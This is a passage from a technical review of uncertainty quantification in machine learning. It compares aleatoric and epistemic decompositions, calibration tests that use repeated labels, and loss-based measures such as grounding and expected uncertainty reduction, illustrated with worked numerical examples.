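The ensemble's variance was the same on both versions, although its error nearly tripled. The better pair-prediction network estimated its own error to within 4% on both and classified the original images as accurately as the ensemble did (94.9%). All the methods trained on the same pairs of labels, but those that didn't predict pairs treated the two labels as separate examples.

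These guarantees assume calibrated pair predictions, which training doesn't ensure. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues avoid this assumption by using a held-out set of pairs. They multiply the model's errors on the two labels, divide by the variance the model reported (after raising very small values to a floor), and average the results. An average above 1 means the reported variances are too small. Multiplying every variance by an upper confidence limit for this average gives valid intervals for the true probabilities, whatever the model or data source. Barber had shown in 2020 that such intervals are impossible in general with one label per input. The intervals cover the true probabilities for a stated share of inputs, but coverage isn't guaranteed for any particular input. The paper's illustration used a million pairs.

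Pair prediction can also handle questions with several valid answers. Suppose a model is asked for a prime below ten. If it has learned all four, it gives 7 a probability of a quarter, and seeing another answer of 7 doesn't change that. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over four candidates, only one of which is right, seeing the right answer raises that answer's probability from a quarter to 1. The first probability divided by the second is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Johnson and colleagues prove that one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the rate of impossible answers. They trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of pi and discarded answers whose ratio was far from 1. The remaining answers contained as few false statements as those kept by the usual filters, or fewer. Some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated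 model, and a few malformed answers had ratios of 10,000 or more.

### Matching the whole second-order distribution

Pairs of labels determine the average and variance of the true probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to the whole second-order distribution. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if each second-order distribution it outputs matches the distribution of true probabilities among the inputs that receive it. For the clear scans, the correct output puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1.

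Under this condition, the aleatoric estimate equals the average true entropy of the inputs that share an output, and the epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of their true distributions from the averaged prediction. That divergence is the excess risk, so the epistemic estimate now includes the bias, at least on average over those inputs. The proof requires no assumption about where the data come from. Jiménez and colleagues called a complete representation unattainable, citing the lack of access to the true distribution, and repeated labels provide some of that access.

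A predictor that correctly matches the distribution of k labels per input is within K/(2√k) of full higher-order calibration, where K is the number of classes. With two classes, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 this way takes 100 labels per input. The entropy split needs more than two labels per input, but the variance split needs only two because θ(1 − θ) depends only on θ and θ².

Ahdritz and colleagues also show how to recalibrate an existing classifier. They group inputs by the classifier's output, collect several labels for each input, and use the observed mixture of label shares as the new prediction for the group. Their formula gives a sufficient number of inputs for coming within 0.1 of the target with 95% probability:

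| Classes | Labels per input | Sufficient inputs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | about 8,200 |
| 10 | 10 | about 12.8 million |

These are worst-case figures. On CIFAR-10H, the method gave useful results with 5,000 calibration images divided among 100 groups. The error in the aleatoric estimate fell with more labels per image, and using more than two helped considerably. The images with the largest epistemic share were mostly unusual but easy for people, such as objects seen from odd angles. Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly poor-quality pictures on which the annotators disagreed.

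A predictor can be higher-order calibrated and still useless, for example if it ignores the input and always outputs the spread of true probabilities over the whole dataset. Repeated labels also don't measure uncertainty for inputs that nobody labelled. A bank with repeated labels for its approved applicants would still know little about the ones it rejects. Some outcomes happen only once, so repeated labels can't be collected for them, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge for a patient's health.

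### Predicting the error directly

Held-out errors are available in almost any application. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses them to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which it defines as excess risk. A second model learns to predict the main model's loss at each input from examples the main model did not train on, because training errors would be too small. Subtracting a noise estimate from the predicted loss gives the epistemic estimate.

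The result depends heavily on the noise estimate, and Lahlou and colleagues consider three situations. If the outcome has no noise, as in a deterministic simulation, there is nothing to subtract. If outcomes can be repeated, as biologists routinely do with laboratory tests, the variance of the repeats estimates the noise. With K repeats, the average squared distance from their mean must be multiplied by K/(K − 1) to give an unbiased estimate, which for two repeats equals half their squared difference. If the noise is unknown, they subtract nothing and treat the predicted loss as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty.

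Subtracting the main network's own noise estimate from the predicted error would hide the bias again, because the noise estimate already includes it. In the regression example, both values would be 0.10, leaving 0. The upper bound avoids this, but it is also 0.10 for an input with a noise variance of 0.10 and no bias. It therefore ranks inputs correctly only if the noise is similar everywhere, which is the condition Lahlou and colleagues set for using it.

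Holding out labelled data is wasteful in active learning, so Lahlou and colleagues record the main model's loss on each newly labelled example just before adding it to the training set. The recorded loss soon goes out of date, because retraining on the example usually reduces the error there. They therefore give the error predictor extra inputs, such as the density of training data around the point and the variance reported by an ensemble or a Gaussian process. In their ablation experiments, the original input alone was not enough. The predictor learns from the held-out losses how strongly ensemble disagreement indicates error.

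Jiménez and colleagues accept that loss prediction is robust to bias, and object only that it requires training and maintaining another model. But that model can also be biased. A single squared error is a very noisy estimate of the average squared error at that input, so the error predictor has to average over neighbouring inputs, and it may underestimate a large error confined to a small region.

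Zhang and colleagues try to improve the noise estimate without repeated labels. In its simplest form, their correction does not remove errors that average to zero, such as 0.3 too high on half the inputs and 0.3 too low on the rest. For noise that varies across inputs, they divide the training set into segments and require the estimated noise to average zero within each. A boundary between the two halves would remove the whole error in this example. Smaller segments remove more of the error but also more of the real noise, because the noise in a small sample doesn't average exactly zero. Repeated labels for the same input are the ideal segment, because the network's error is identical for all of them and cancels completely, and the factor K/(K − 1) corrects for the noise removed.

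### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test of second-order predictions that needs only one label per input. Ordinary calibration concerns only the averaged prediction. A predictor is epistemically calibrated if, among the inputs given the same second-order distribution, the share labelled "yes" equals that distribution's mean.

Suppose an ensemble's average predicted probability of "yes" is 0.7 for every input in two equally large groups. In the first group, all members predict 0.7. In the second, half predict 0.5 and half predict 0.9. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second turn out "yes", the ensemble is calibrated in the ordinary sense but not epistemically. Epistemic calibration would require 70% of each group to turn out "yes".

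The main theorem is that, for an epistemically calibrated predictor, the spread of the second-order distribution adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. If the mean is 0.7, then 70% of such inputs are "yes", whether or not the members agree. So if disagreement helps to find a model's mistakes after accounting for the averaged prediction, the model can't be epistemically calibrated. The theorem covers only single outcomes. In the X-ray example, the spread of a correct second-order distribution would show whether a scan was ambiguous or merely unrecognised, but this difference appears in the labels only when the same scan has a second one.

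Hoarau restates the condition in terms of variance. Take the inputs that share an output, and let r be the share of them that turn out "yes". The average squared distance between the members' predictions and r is

(r − mean)² + variance of the members' predictions.

The condition holds exactly when this equals the variance. The Expected Epistemic Calibration Error measures departures from the condition. It groups test inputs on which the members made similar predictions, computes the average squared distance and the average reported variance in each group, and averages the absolute differences between them, weighted by group size. Hoarau proves that this estimate converges to the true value as the test set, the ensemble and the number of groups grow. However, the grouping has one dimension for every ensemble member, so the groups quickly become sparse as members are added.

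The variance appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, so the error measure is the squared calibration gap (r − mean)², apart from the effects of grouping. Hoarau presents epistemic calibration as a check on whether the reported uncertainty is faithful, but an ensemble can pass with a spread that is far too wide or too narrow. The X-ray scenarios show how epistemic calibration differs from higher-order calibration.

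| True probabilities of the scans | Output for every scan | Epistemically calibrated? | Higher-order calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | All weight on 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| All 0.5 | Half on 0, half on 1 | Yes | No |
| Half 0, half 1 | All weight on 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Half 0, half 1 | Half on 0, half on 1 | Yes | Yes |

Hoarau calls the result complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, who measure bias against the true probability at each input and conclude that no second-order method can capture it. Hoarau compares predictions with the average outcome over all inputs that receive the same model output, and concludes that a calibrated model can be trusted locally in that sense. The claims are compatible, and the theorem supports part of the earlier argument because it rules out using the spread as a signal of bias in a calibrated model.

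Among inputs that share an output, the average squared error of the averaged prediction is (r − mean)² plus the variance of the true probabilities. The test responds only to the first term, so the average squared bias it misses equals the variance. For example, the simple classifier described earlier gives 0.7 to two equally common kinds of input with true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45. If every ensemble member does the same, r is 0.7 and both the epistemic calibration error and the epistemic estimate are 0, yet the prediction is wrong by 0.25 at every input. Pairs of labels would reveal the average squared error of 0.0625.

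The definition allows less bias when the model distinguishes inputs more finely. If every input had its own output, it would require the exact true probability for each input. But each group would then hold a single label, which is not enough to check that probability. Any practical test therefore has to group inputs and average over their differences.

In a simulation with two overlapping clouds of points, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly epistemically calibrated, as it should be when its assumptions hold. Random forests had the largest error among the methods with a genuine second-order distribution, though it fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50. Hoarau then split CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "cat or not". Errors were at most 0.01 for deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout and 0.03 to 0.04 for random forests. Logistic regression's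 error rounded to zero on nine tasks but was 0.24 for trucks.

These figures look better than they are. The measure is in squared units, so 0.01 can mean a gap of 0.1 between the prediction and the observed frequency. The tasks are also easy to score well on, because only a tenth of the images belong to each class. A model that gave every image a 10% chance of belonging to the class would have no epistemic calibration error and 90% accuracy. The deep ensembles' accuracy was between 88% and 92%.

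### Rescaling the two parts

Held-out data can also correct the scale of an ensemble's estimates. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by one constant, which raises or lowers the confidence of all its predictions together. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, argue that this can't help an ensemble that overstates the noise and understates epistemic uncertainty, which they expect when regularisation is too strong. Their method divides every member's scores by one constant, c₁, then multiplies each member's distance from the average score by a second, c₂. It chooses the pair that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data.

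Suppose two members have scores of 3 and 1 in favour of "yes", giving probabilities of 0.953 and 0.731, with an average of 0.842. Setting c₂ to 2 moves the scores to 4 and 0, and the average probability drops to 0.741. If both members scored 2, their probabilities would stay at 0.881. The method can therefore lower confidence where members disagree without lowering it where they agree.

On text-classification tasks, Heiss and colleagues report log losses up to 15% lower than with the best existing calibration methods. Ensembles of five recalibrated models sometimes beat ensembles of up to 50 models with ordinary temperature scaling. This suggests that the balance between noise and disagreement in ordinary ensembles is often wrong, and that a constant factor corrects part of the error.

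The method can't recover an error that all members share, because the term c₂ multiplies is zero when they agree. A lower log loss doesn't show that the two parts are right either, since it depends only on the averaged prediction. Two members with scores of 4 and 0 have an average predicted probability of 0.741, as do two members that both score 1.05, but the epistemic estimate is positive for the first pair and zero for the second.

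### Testing the practical advice

Besides their advice to assess bias separately and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, Jiménez and colleagues recommend using several complementary methods.

The advice about bias is sound, but held-out validation alone may not be enough to follow it. A held-out squared error of 0.10 could be a noise variance of 0.01 plus a squared bias of 0.09, or all noise. Averaging the signed errors over a region helps if the bias has the same sign throughout. With a noise variance of 0.01, the average of ten errors has a standard error of about 0.03, so a bias of 0.3 would be obvious. On the rapidly oscillating part of the simulated curve, the errors change sign from one wave to the next and would mostly cancel. Repeated outcomes can reveal the bias there too, because the product of two errors at the same input is positive on average whether the prediction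 is too high or too low.

The lower-bound rule is unsafe. A method can overestimate the variance, as three of the seven did on the taxi data and as ensembles do when their starting weights are too widely spread. The rule can fail even when the variance estimate is accurate, because the prediction is usually the ensemble's average. With no bias or data variance, the average of a very large ensemble would have almost no excess risk, even though its members could still disagree widely. An epistemic estimate can be treated as a lower bound only after someone has checked its scale, for example against the products of errors from paired labels.

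Using several methods helps only if they draw on different information. On the taxi data, the ordinary and bootstrapped ensembles agreed closely, but both gave estimates about a third too low. Estimates from all seven methods differed widely, and nothing in them indicated which was closest to the reference variance. Combining an ensemble with held-out errors and a few hundred repeated labels is better, because the held-out errors include the bias that the ensemble omits and the repeated labels separate that bias from the noise.

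## Decompositions that include the distance from the truth

Held-out errors and repeated labels provide information about real outcomes that an ensemble's members can't. Two recent accounts include that difference in their definitions. Both start from a decision and a loss that scores it, and derive measures of uncertainty from these instead of assuming two kinds of uncertainty and looking for formulas to match.

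### Too many quantities for two words

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use these two terms for more quantities than two terms can distinguish. "Aleatoric uncertainty" has meant the randomness of the process that generates the training data, the randomness of the evaluation data, the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, and the entropy that would remain in a model's prediction after unlimited data. "Epistemic uncertainty" has meant the entropy of the model's parameters, mutual information, and the reduction in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring.

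These quantities agree in some special cases, but they can differ even for a coin. Suppose someone regards every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the coin is in fact fair. Their predictive entropy of 0.693 nats splits into an aleatoric estimate of 0.5, which is the average entropy, and an epistemic estimate of 0.193. The true entropy of a toss, however, is 0.693 nats. After thousands of tosses, the person will be almost sure that the coin is fair. The epistemic estimate will have fallen to almost zero and the aleatoric estimate will have risen to about 0.693, so the predictive entropy will be about the same as at the start.

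### Uncertainty as the loss someone expects

Bickford Smith and colleagues consider a person who must choose an action without knowing some fact, where the loss depends on both the action and the fact. The person picks the action with the lowest expected loss under their own beliefs. The paper uses that expected loss as its measure of uncertainty, an idea from 1960s statistics. If the action is a single number and the loss is squared error, the measure is the variance. If the action is a probability forecast and the loss is log loss, it is the entropy.

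Other decisions give other measures of uncertainty. Suppose a factory loses 10 by shipping a faulty part and 1 by scrapping a good one. If the probability of a fault is 0.5, scrapping is better and its expected loss is 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0.5. If the probability is 0.1, shipping has an expected loss of 1 and scrapping has one of 0.9, so the uncertainty is 0.9. The uncertainty is therefore higher at 0.1 than at 0.5, although entropy is highest at 0.5. On this account, the loss determines the measure, so nobody has to choose one by taste.

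### Expected uncertainty reduction

New data change a person's beliefs, and therefore the uncertainty measured in this way. Write h(b) for the uncertainty of the current belief b, and b′ for the belief after new data arrive. The expected uncertainty reduction is

h(b) − average of h(b′),

where the average covers the data that might arrive. To calculate it, someone has to specify a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. The learning method need not be Bayesian, and it need not have several members. If the amount of new data is unlimited, the reduction is the reducible part of the uncertainty and the rest is irreducible.

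Under log loss, the person with the uniform belief about a coin starts with a probability of heads of 1/2 and an entropy of 0.693. One toss moves the probability to either 2/3 or 1/3, and the entropy falls to 0.637 either way. With more tosses, the reduction depends on the coin.

| New tosses | Reduction the person would forecast | Average reduction if the coin is fair | Average reduction if it lands heads 95% of the time |
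|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.036 | 0.330 |
| Unlimited | 0.193 | 0 | 0.495 |

The person's forecast of how much unlimited tosses will reduce their uncertainty is the mutual information. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that, if enough data would determine the parameters, this forecast has the lowest expected squared error under the person's beliefs. It can still be poor, and here it is wrong by 0.193 for one coin and 0.302 for the other. With the fair coin, the early tosses also make the person overconfident, and later tosses correct this.

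In their own simulations, which included a fair coin, the estimate was inaccurate after few observations and improved as observations accumulated. Yet mutual information works better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label, even in settings where it is the worse estimate of the long-run reduction. They suggest that mutual information tracks how much the next label will reveal about the parameters more closely than it tracks the long-run reduction, and that this short-run quantity matters more in active learning, which looks only a few labels ahead. This explanation fits their results, but they don't claim that it holds everywhere.

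The data-collection policy matters as much as the loss, as the hidden coin example showed. Young therefore defines irreducible uncertainty relative to a stated set of plans for acquiring data, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depend on which experiments are available.

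In practice, users don't know what the new data will be, so they have to simulate them from the current model. They often have to approximate the retraining too, so the errors are likely to grow with the amount of simulated data. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend focusing less on the split that assumes unlimited data and more on the reduction in uncertainty that a realistic batch would bring.

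### Why low uncertainty is no reason for trust

Every quantity so far uses a person's or a model's own beliefs to calculate the expected loss. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.7 has an uncertainty of 0.611 nats under log loss, whatever the true probability is. Their actual average loss is 0.399 if the true probability is 0.95, 0.611 if it is 0.7, and 1.119 if it is 0.1.

For this reason, Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish the model's uncertainty, its performance on real outcomes, and the dispersion of those outcomes. Performance minus dispersion is the excess risk, which for the three true probabilities is 0.201, 0 and 0.794. A model's uncertainty can be used to estimate its future loss, but the estimate is only as good as the model's beliefs. The researchers conclude that nobody can tell from uncertainty alone whether to trust a model, and that some check against outside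 evidence is essential.

### Adding the truth to the usual split

Alamri and colleagues turn that outside check into a term of the formula. They imagine that outcomes come from the model's prediction q, and ask how well the true distribution p would have forecast them. Under log loss the expected loss is

−Σ q(y) log p(y),

which they call the subjective risk of the truth. It is large if the model gives weight to outcomes that hardly ever happen.

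For an ensemble, average this over the members. The formula is linear in q, so the average depends only on the members' average prediction q̄. Adding and subtracting Σ q̄(y) log q̄(y) gives

average subjective risk = Σ q̄(y) log ( q̄(y) / p(y) ) + H(q̄).

The sum is the divergence D(q̄, p) between the averaged prediction and the truth. The entropy H(q̄) is the total uncertainty of the usual split, which is already the average disagreement plus the average entropy. Altogether,

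average subjective risk = D(q̄, p) + average of D(qₘ, q̄) + average of H(qₘ).

Alamri and colleagues name the terms grounding, predictive disagreement and average predictive entropy, and prove the same identity for strictly proper losses in general. Disagreement is the usual epistemic estimate and average entropy is the usual aleatoric estimate, so these estimates leave out grounding.

In the earlier example every member gave an event a probability of 0.7 when the true probability was 0.95. The identity becomes

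0.935 = 0.324 + 0 + 0.611.

The usual split contains only the 0 and the 0.611, so it attributes everything to noise. Now let half the members say 0.9 and half say 0.5, so that the average is still 0.7:

0.935 = 0.324 + 0.102 + 0.509.

Disagreement has taken 0.102 from the average entropy, and the grounding is the same as before because it depends only on the average.

The grounding of a real ensemble contains more than bias. The theorem averages over training sets and seeds together, but a deep ensemble has only one training set. In the earlier example, the networks' predictions averaged 2 on training set A and 5 on training set B. If the true mean is 4, the overall average of 3.5 has a squared distance of 0.25 from the truth. The squared distance is 4 for the ensemble trained on A and 1 for the one trained on B, which average 2.5. The extra 2.25 is the data variance, which cannot be measured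 from either ensemble alone. Both omissions that Jiménez and colleagues describe, the bias and the variation across training sets, therefore end up in the grounding of a deep ensemble.

### The two directions of the distance

The bias-variance identity that Jiménez and colleagues use takes the divergence from the truth to the prediction. For a prediction of 0.7 and a truth of 0.95, this divergence, the excess risk, is 0.201 nats, while the grounding is 0.324. The two differ because they average over different distributions. The excess risk averages over the true distribution, where "no" happens only 5% of the time, so the model's exaggerated 30% has little effect. The grounding averages over the model's distribution, where "no" happens 30% of the time, and each "no" counts heavily because its true probability is so low.

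Extreme cases make the contrast plainer.

| True probability | Prediction | Excess risk (truth to prediction) | Grounding (prediction to truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.357 | Infinite |
| 0.7 | 1 | Infinite | 0.357 |

Excess risk penalizes a model most for ruling out something that does happen, while grounding penalizes it most for allowing something that can't. Alamri and colleagues regard the second error as a form of hallucination, and cite studies of language models that link the direction of the divergence used in grounding to invented content.

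The reversed direction also has an advantage, because it makes the disagreement term exactly equal to mutual information, which the variance term in the bias-variance identity only approximates. Its drawback is that the grounding term no longer equals the forecaster's extra log loss. If the true probability is 0.95, a forecaster who says 0.7 incurs an average extra log loss of 0.201 per event, but the reversed grounding term is 0.324. With squared error the direction doesn't matter, since both give (0.95 − 0.7)² = 0.0625.

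The sum of the three terms can also be misleading. If the true probability is 0.5, every outcome has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 under the truth, so the subjective risk is 0.693 whatever the model predicts. A correct prediction of 0.5 gives 0 + 0 + 0.693, and a badly overconfident prediction of 0.9 gives 0.368 + 0 + 0.325. For this reason, Alamri and colleagues warn that the total needs to be interpreted by looking at its parts.

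### Reducible by which resource?

Expected uncertainty reduction makes reducibility depend on the data. Alamri and colleagues make it depend on the model class and computation too, using types of error that are standard in learning theory. Besides approximation error, these are optimisation error, which arises when training stops short of the best fit to the training data, and estimation error, which arises because the data are finite. For each type of error, they define a gap that consists of a change in grounding and a change in entropy.

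Here is an invented case at a single input where the true probability is 0.7.

| Prediction | Probability of "yes" | Grounding (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network stopped early | 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.500 |
| Best fit to the training data | 0.9 | 0.116 | 0.325 |
| Best model in the class | 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.673 |
| Truth | 0.7 | 0 | 0.611 |

Each gap is the difference between neighbouring rows. More computation would move the network's prediction from 0.8 to 0.9, which is more certain but further from the truth. Unlimited data would then move it to 0.6, which is closer to the truth but less certain. A richer class of models would then move it to 0.7, reducing both the distance and the entropy. Because more data raises the entropy while more computation and a richer class lower it, calling a fixed share of the network's 0.500 nats "reducible" would make no sense here.

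They found the same patterns in 100 runs of a simulated yes-or-no problem with a curved boundary between the classes. A neural network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data raised the entropy of its predictions and brought them closer to the truth. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, settled on predictions more uncertain than the truth, and more data did not remove the difference.

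They then varied the width of the network's layers from 1 to 64 units. With 20,000 examples, networks with one or two units per layer were again too uncertain, but wider layers removed the excess. The usual split would probably count that excess as noise, because no amount of data removes it, even though a bigger network does. With 200 examples, extra width helped only up to a point, after which the networks became overconfident and their grounding rose. On one such training set, the networks of width 2 and width 64 were equally far from the truth, although the first was too uncertain and the second was overconfident.

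The reduction that Bickford Smith and colleagues define is one part of this scheme. If training converges on the best model in the class, the expected reduction from unlimited data equals the entropy part of the estimation gap, averaged over inputs. It excludes the effects of computation and model class, as well as grounding, which Bickford Smith and colleagues treat separately as part of evaluation.

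### Other measures derived from a loss

Several groups have derived families of uncertainty measures from a loss, and the families differ mainly in what replaces the unknown truth. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) starts with the excess risk, which is the divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one. It then replaces each of the two distributions with either the individual ensemble members or their average. For two members that predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, log loss gives four different epistemic estimates.

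| Stand-in for the truth | Stand-in for the prediction | Epistemic estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Members | 0.220 |
| Members | Average (mutual information) | 0.102 |
| Average | Members | 0.118 |
| Average | Average | 0 |

All four are zero if the members agree, even on a wrong answer.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, sort measures in a similar way, with three options for the model that makes the prediction and three for the stand-in for the truth. They start from the cross-entropy between the prediction and the truth, which for a single model equals the subjective risk above. Unlike most authors, they treat the aleatoric part as a property of the predicting model, not of the world. That reading fits the 0.611 in the example much better than "noise" does, but it leaves the noise itself unmeasured.

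Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, keep the usual stand-ins for the truth and vary the loss. The zero-one loss counts wrong answers, and its epistemic estimate is zero whenever the members agree on the most likely label. With two labels, members that give the same label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 therefore score 0, although their mutual information is 0.063 nats. For selective prediction, the best measure was total uncertainty built from the loss that scores the task, as Bickford Smith and colleagues' argument would suggest. Mutual information did best at detecting unfamiliar images, and the zero-one epistemic estimate did best at active learning. People can choose the measure from the loss when the task has an obvious one, but otherwise they still have to experiment.

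A stand-in for the truth can expose a model's bias if it doesn't come from that model. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, score a prediction against every truth that remains plausible given the data and the correct prior. Under squared error, the epistemic part is the variance of the plausible truths plus the squared distance between the prediction and their mean. They call that distance the deployment gap.

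In the earlier example with a prior variance of 0.1, suppose that ten observations average 1. The plausible true means then centre on 0.5 with a variance of 0.05. Someone who predicts 0.5 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.05, and someone who predicts the raw average of 1 has 0.05 + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.30. If the true mean is 1, the second person's excess risk is zero, but only by luck. Wizgall and colleagues think a measure of uncertainty shouldn't be lower because of luck that the data couldn't have revealed.

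They built 13 datasets with real inputs and simulated outcomes, so they could compute the correct posterior, and tested 17 methods. Most methods followed the posterior variance more closely than the full epistemic part and missed the bias of their own predictions. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest. These results support the complaint about bias across many more methods than the eight that Jiménez and colleagues tried. However, the tests covered only regression problems whose prior the researchers had written themselves, and the correct prior is unknown for ordinary data.

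### What it would take to measure grounding

Alamri and colleagues describe grounding as generally an "oracle quantity", meaning that only someone who knows the truth could calculate it. Their identity shows exactly what the missing part is, but it doesn't give its value for a particular photograph or patient.

Under log loss, grounding is even harder to estimate than excess risk, which requires only samples of real outcomes. Estimating grounding requires the logarithm of the true probability of every outcome the model allows, including outcomes that don't appear in the sample. If fifty people label an image and none of them chooses "cat", the estimated probability of "cat" is zero, and the estimated grounding is infinite for every network that gives "cat" a nonzero probability, as a softmax output always does. In a problem with no noise, the true grounding would also be infinite for those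 networks, however accurate they were.

Squared error avoids this difficulty because the distance is the same in both directions and can be measured from the errors on paired labels. With some repeated labels, a practitioner can estimate all three terms of the squared-error version, at least on average over a group of inputs. For log loss, it is better to estimate the excess risk.

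## Finer lists of sources and the case for keeping two kinds

Alamri and colleagues tie each change in uncertainty to a resource, such as more data or a richer class of models. Other researchers list the causes of uncertainty, some of which are neither aleatoric nor epistemic. Defenders of the split reply that two kinds are enough, provided people say what they can change.

### How a missing variable looks like noise

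Gruber, Schenk and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, and count everything else as epistemic. They then trace uncertainty back to how people produce data. The causes they list include a limited sample, the wrong type of model, missing variables, badly measured variables, and changes in the world after training. The approach borrows from survey statistics, where "total survey error" covers the mistakes that enter at each stage of a survey. They also matched noise, variance and bias to aleatoric, estimation and model uncertainty respectively, two years before Jiménez and colleagues based their argument on the same decomposition.

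Suppose a clinic predicts how many days patients need to recover from an operation, using only their age. Half of its 60-year-old patients smoke, but the clinic doesn't record this. Non-smokers take 10 days on average, with a variance of 4, and smokers take 14 days, with a variance of 16. The best prediction from age alone is 12 days, which is 2 days wrong for each group. The law of total variance gives

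variance given age = average variance within the groups + average squared error from not knowing the group,

or 14 = 10 + 4. Anyone who sees only ages will treat all 14 as noise.

If the clinic starts recording who smokes, the 4 becomes uncertainty it can reduce with data, though at first it will know little about smokers. The average recovery time of n recorded smokers has a variance of 16/n, which is 4 for four smokers and 0.16 for a hundred. For a new smoker, the old prediction of 12 days has an expected squared error of 16 + 2² = 20, and so does the average of four recorded smokers. Recording smoking therefore improves predictions for smokers only once the clinic has data on at least five of them.

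A missing variable can also make the noise estimate too high for some people and too low for others. The variance of 14 gives a 95% interval of about 4.7 to 19.3 days. If recovery times within each group follow a normal distribution, this interval contains 99.6% of non-smokers but only 90% of smokers. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the missing variable has no effect on the average outcome. For example, some annotators may label images less reliably than others, but ordinary training would ignore the annotator's identity because it doesn't help to predict the label.

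They also reject the common view that flexible networks make model uncertainty negligible, arguing that it assumes the inputs include every relevant variable, measured without error. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which model the network is compared with. Given enough records, a flexible network would learn the 12 days and the variance of 14 exactly, so it would have no excess risk relative to the best predictor based on age alone, but it would do worse than a model that also uses smoking status.

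Authors disagree about which kind of uncertainty an extra input variable reduces. Heiss and colleagues say that adding one can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues say in their introduction that extra inputs can reduce epistemic uncertainty, although by their own definition the reduction would be aleatoric.

### Causes and remedies

Errors in measuring an input can look like noise too. For example, a machine's output might always equal its temperature, which a gauge measures with some error. If the temperature and the error are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then the best prediction of the output is half the gauge's reading, and the output has a variance of 0.5 around that prediction. Suppose the factory then installs a perfect gauge but keeps the model fitted to the old gauge's readings. For a reading of 3, the model predicts 1.5 with a noise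 variance of 0.5, although the output is certain to be 3.

The factory can reduce the original variance of 0.5 only if it can buy a better gauge, so the cause alone doesn't settle whether the variance is reducible. Young reports that Baan and colleagues made the general point in 2023 that the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility are independent questions. Careless labelling is a fault in the data, but people can often reduce it. If annotators mislabel 10% of images independently, taking the majority of three labels on a yes-or-no question cuts the error rate to 2.8%. Someone who must run a network on a cheap sensor, however, may have no way to fix a model that is too small for its task.

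*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates the questions in a similar way. Physicists' older labels, "statistical" and "systematic", classify an uncertainty by where it comes from, while "aleatoric" and "epistemic" classify it by its nature. On this reading, a list of causes is compatible with the two-part split. The five sources listed by Jiménez and colleagues help someone decide what to investigate, who can still ask whether anything available would reduce the uncertainty from each source.

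### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift is the cause of uncertainty that researchers have most often treated as a separate kind. Malinin and Gales did so in 2018 because they wanted a model that could tell uncertainty due to noise or overlapping classes apart from uncertainty due to an unfamiliar input.

Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, call the third kind domain uncertainty. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the input, and has nothing to say about whether the input makes sense. They argue that a model should also estimate p(x), how likely such an input is in the first place. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes:

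p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x).

A skin lesion classifier might give a photograph of a coffee stain a 90% chance of being benign. The input density p(x) should be very low for that photograph, so a user who checked it would know to ignore the 90%.

This would help with Young's hidden coin, where fully trained networks agreed on 0.5 in a region without training data, because an estimate of p(x) would be close to zero there. It would not help when a straight line is fitted to a curve, because the line can be wrong even for the most common inputs. It also would not detect a change in the outcomes. If a city closes a bridge, for example, the same taxi journeys start to take longer, but both factors still describe the old traffic.

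The product of p(x) and the outcome probability is also less useful than the two factors separately. An input with p(x) = 0.01 and an outcome probability of 0.9 gives 0.009, and so does an input with p(x) = 0.09 and an outcome probability of 0.1. The product therefore doesn't distinguish a rare input with a confident answer from a more common input with an unlikely one. For continuous inputs, p(x) is a density, so its size depends on the units. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the density by 255 once for each pixel. A user would therefore have to choose a threshold by comparison with familiar inputs.

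### Requests that leave something out

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the aleatoric and epistemic kinds are too limited for language models that act for a user in open, interactive settings. One category they want to add is underspecification, where the user has not supplied all the information or made the task clear, so the gap is in the request rather than in the training data or the model.

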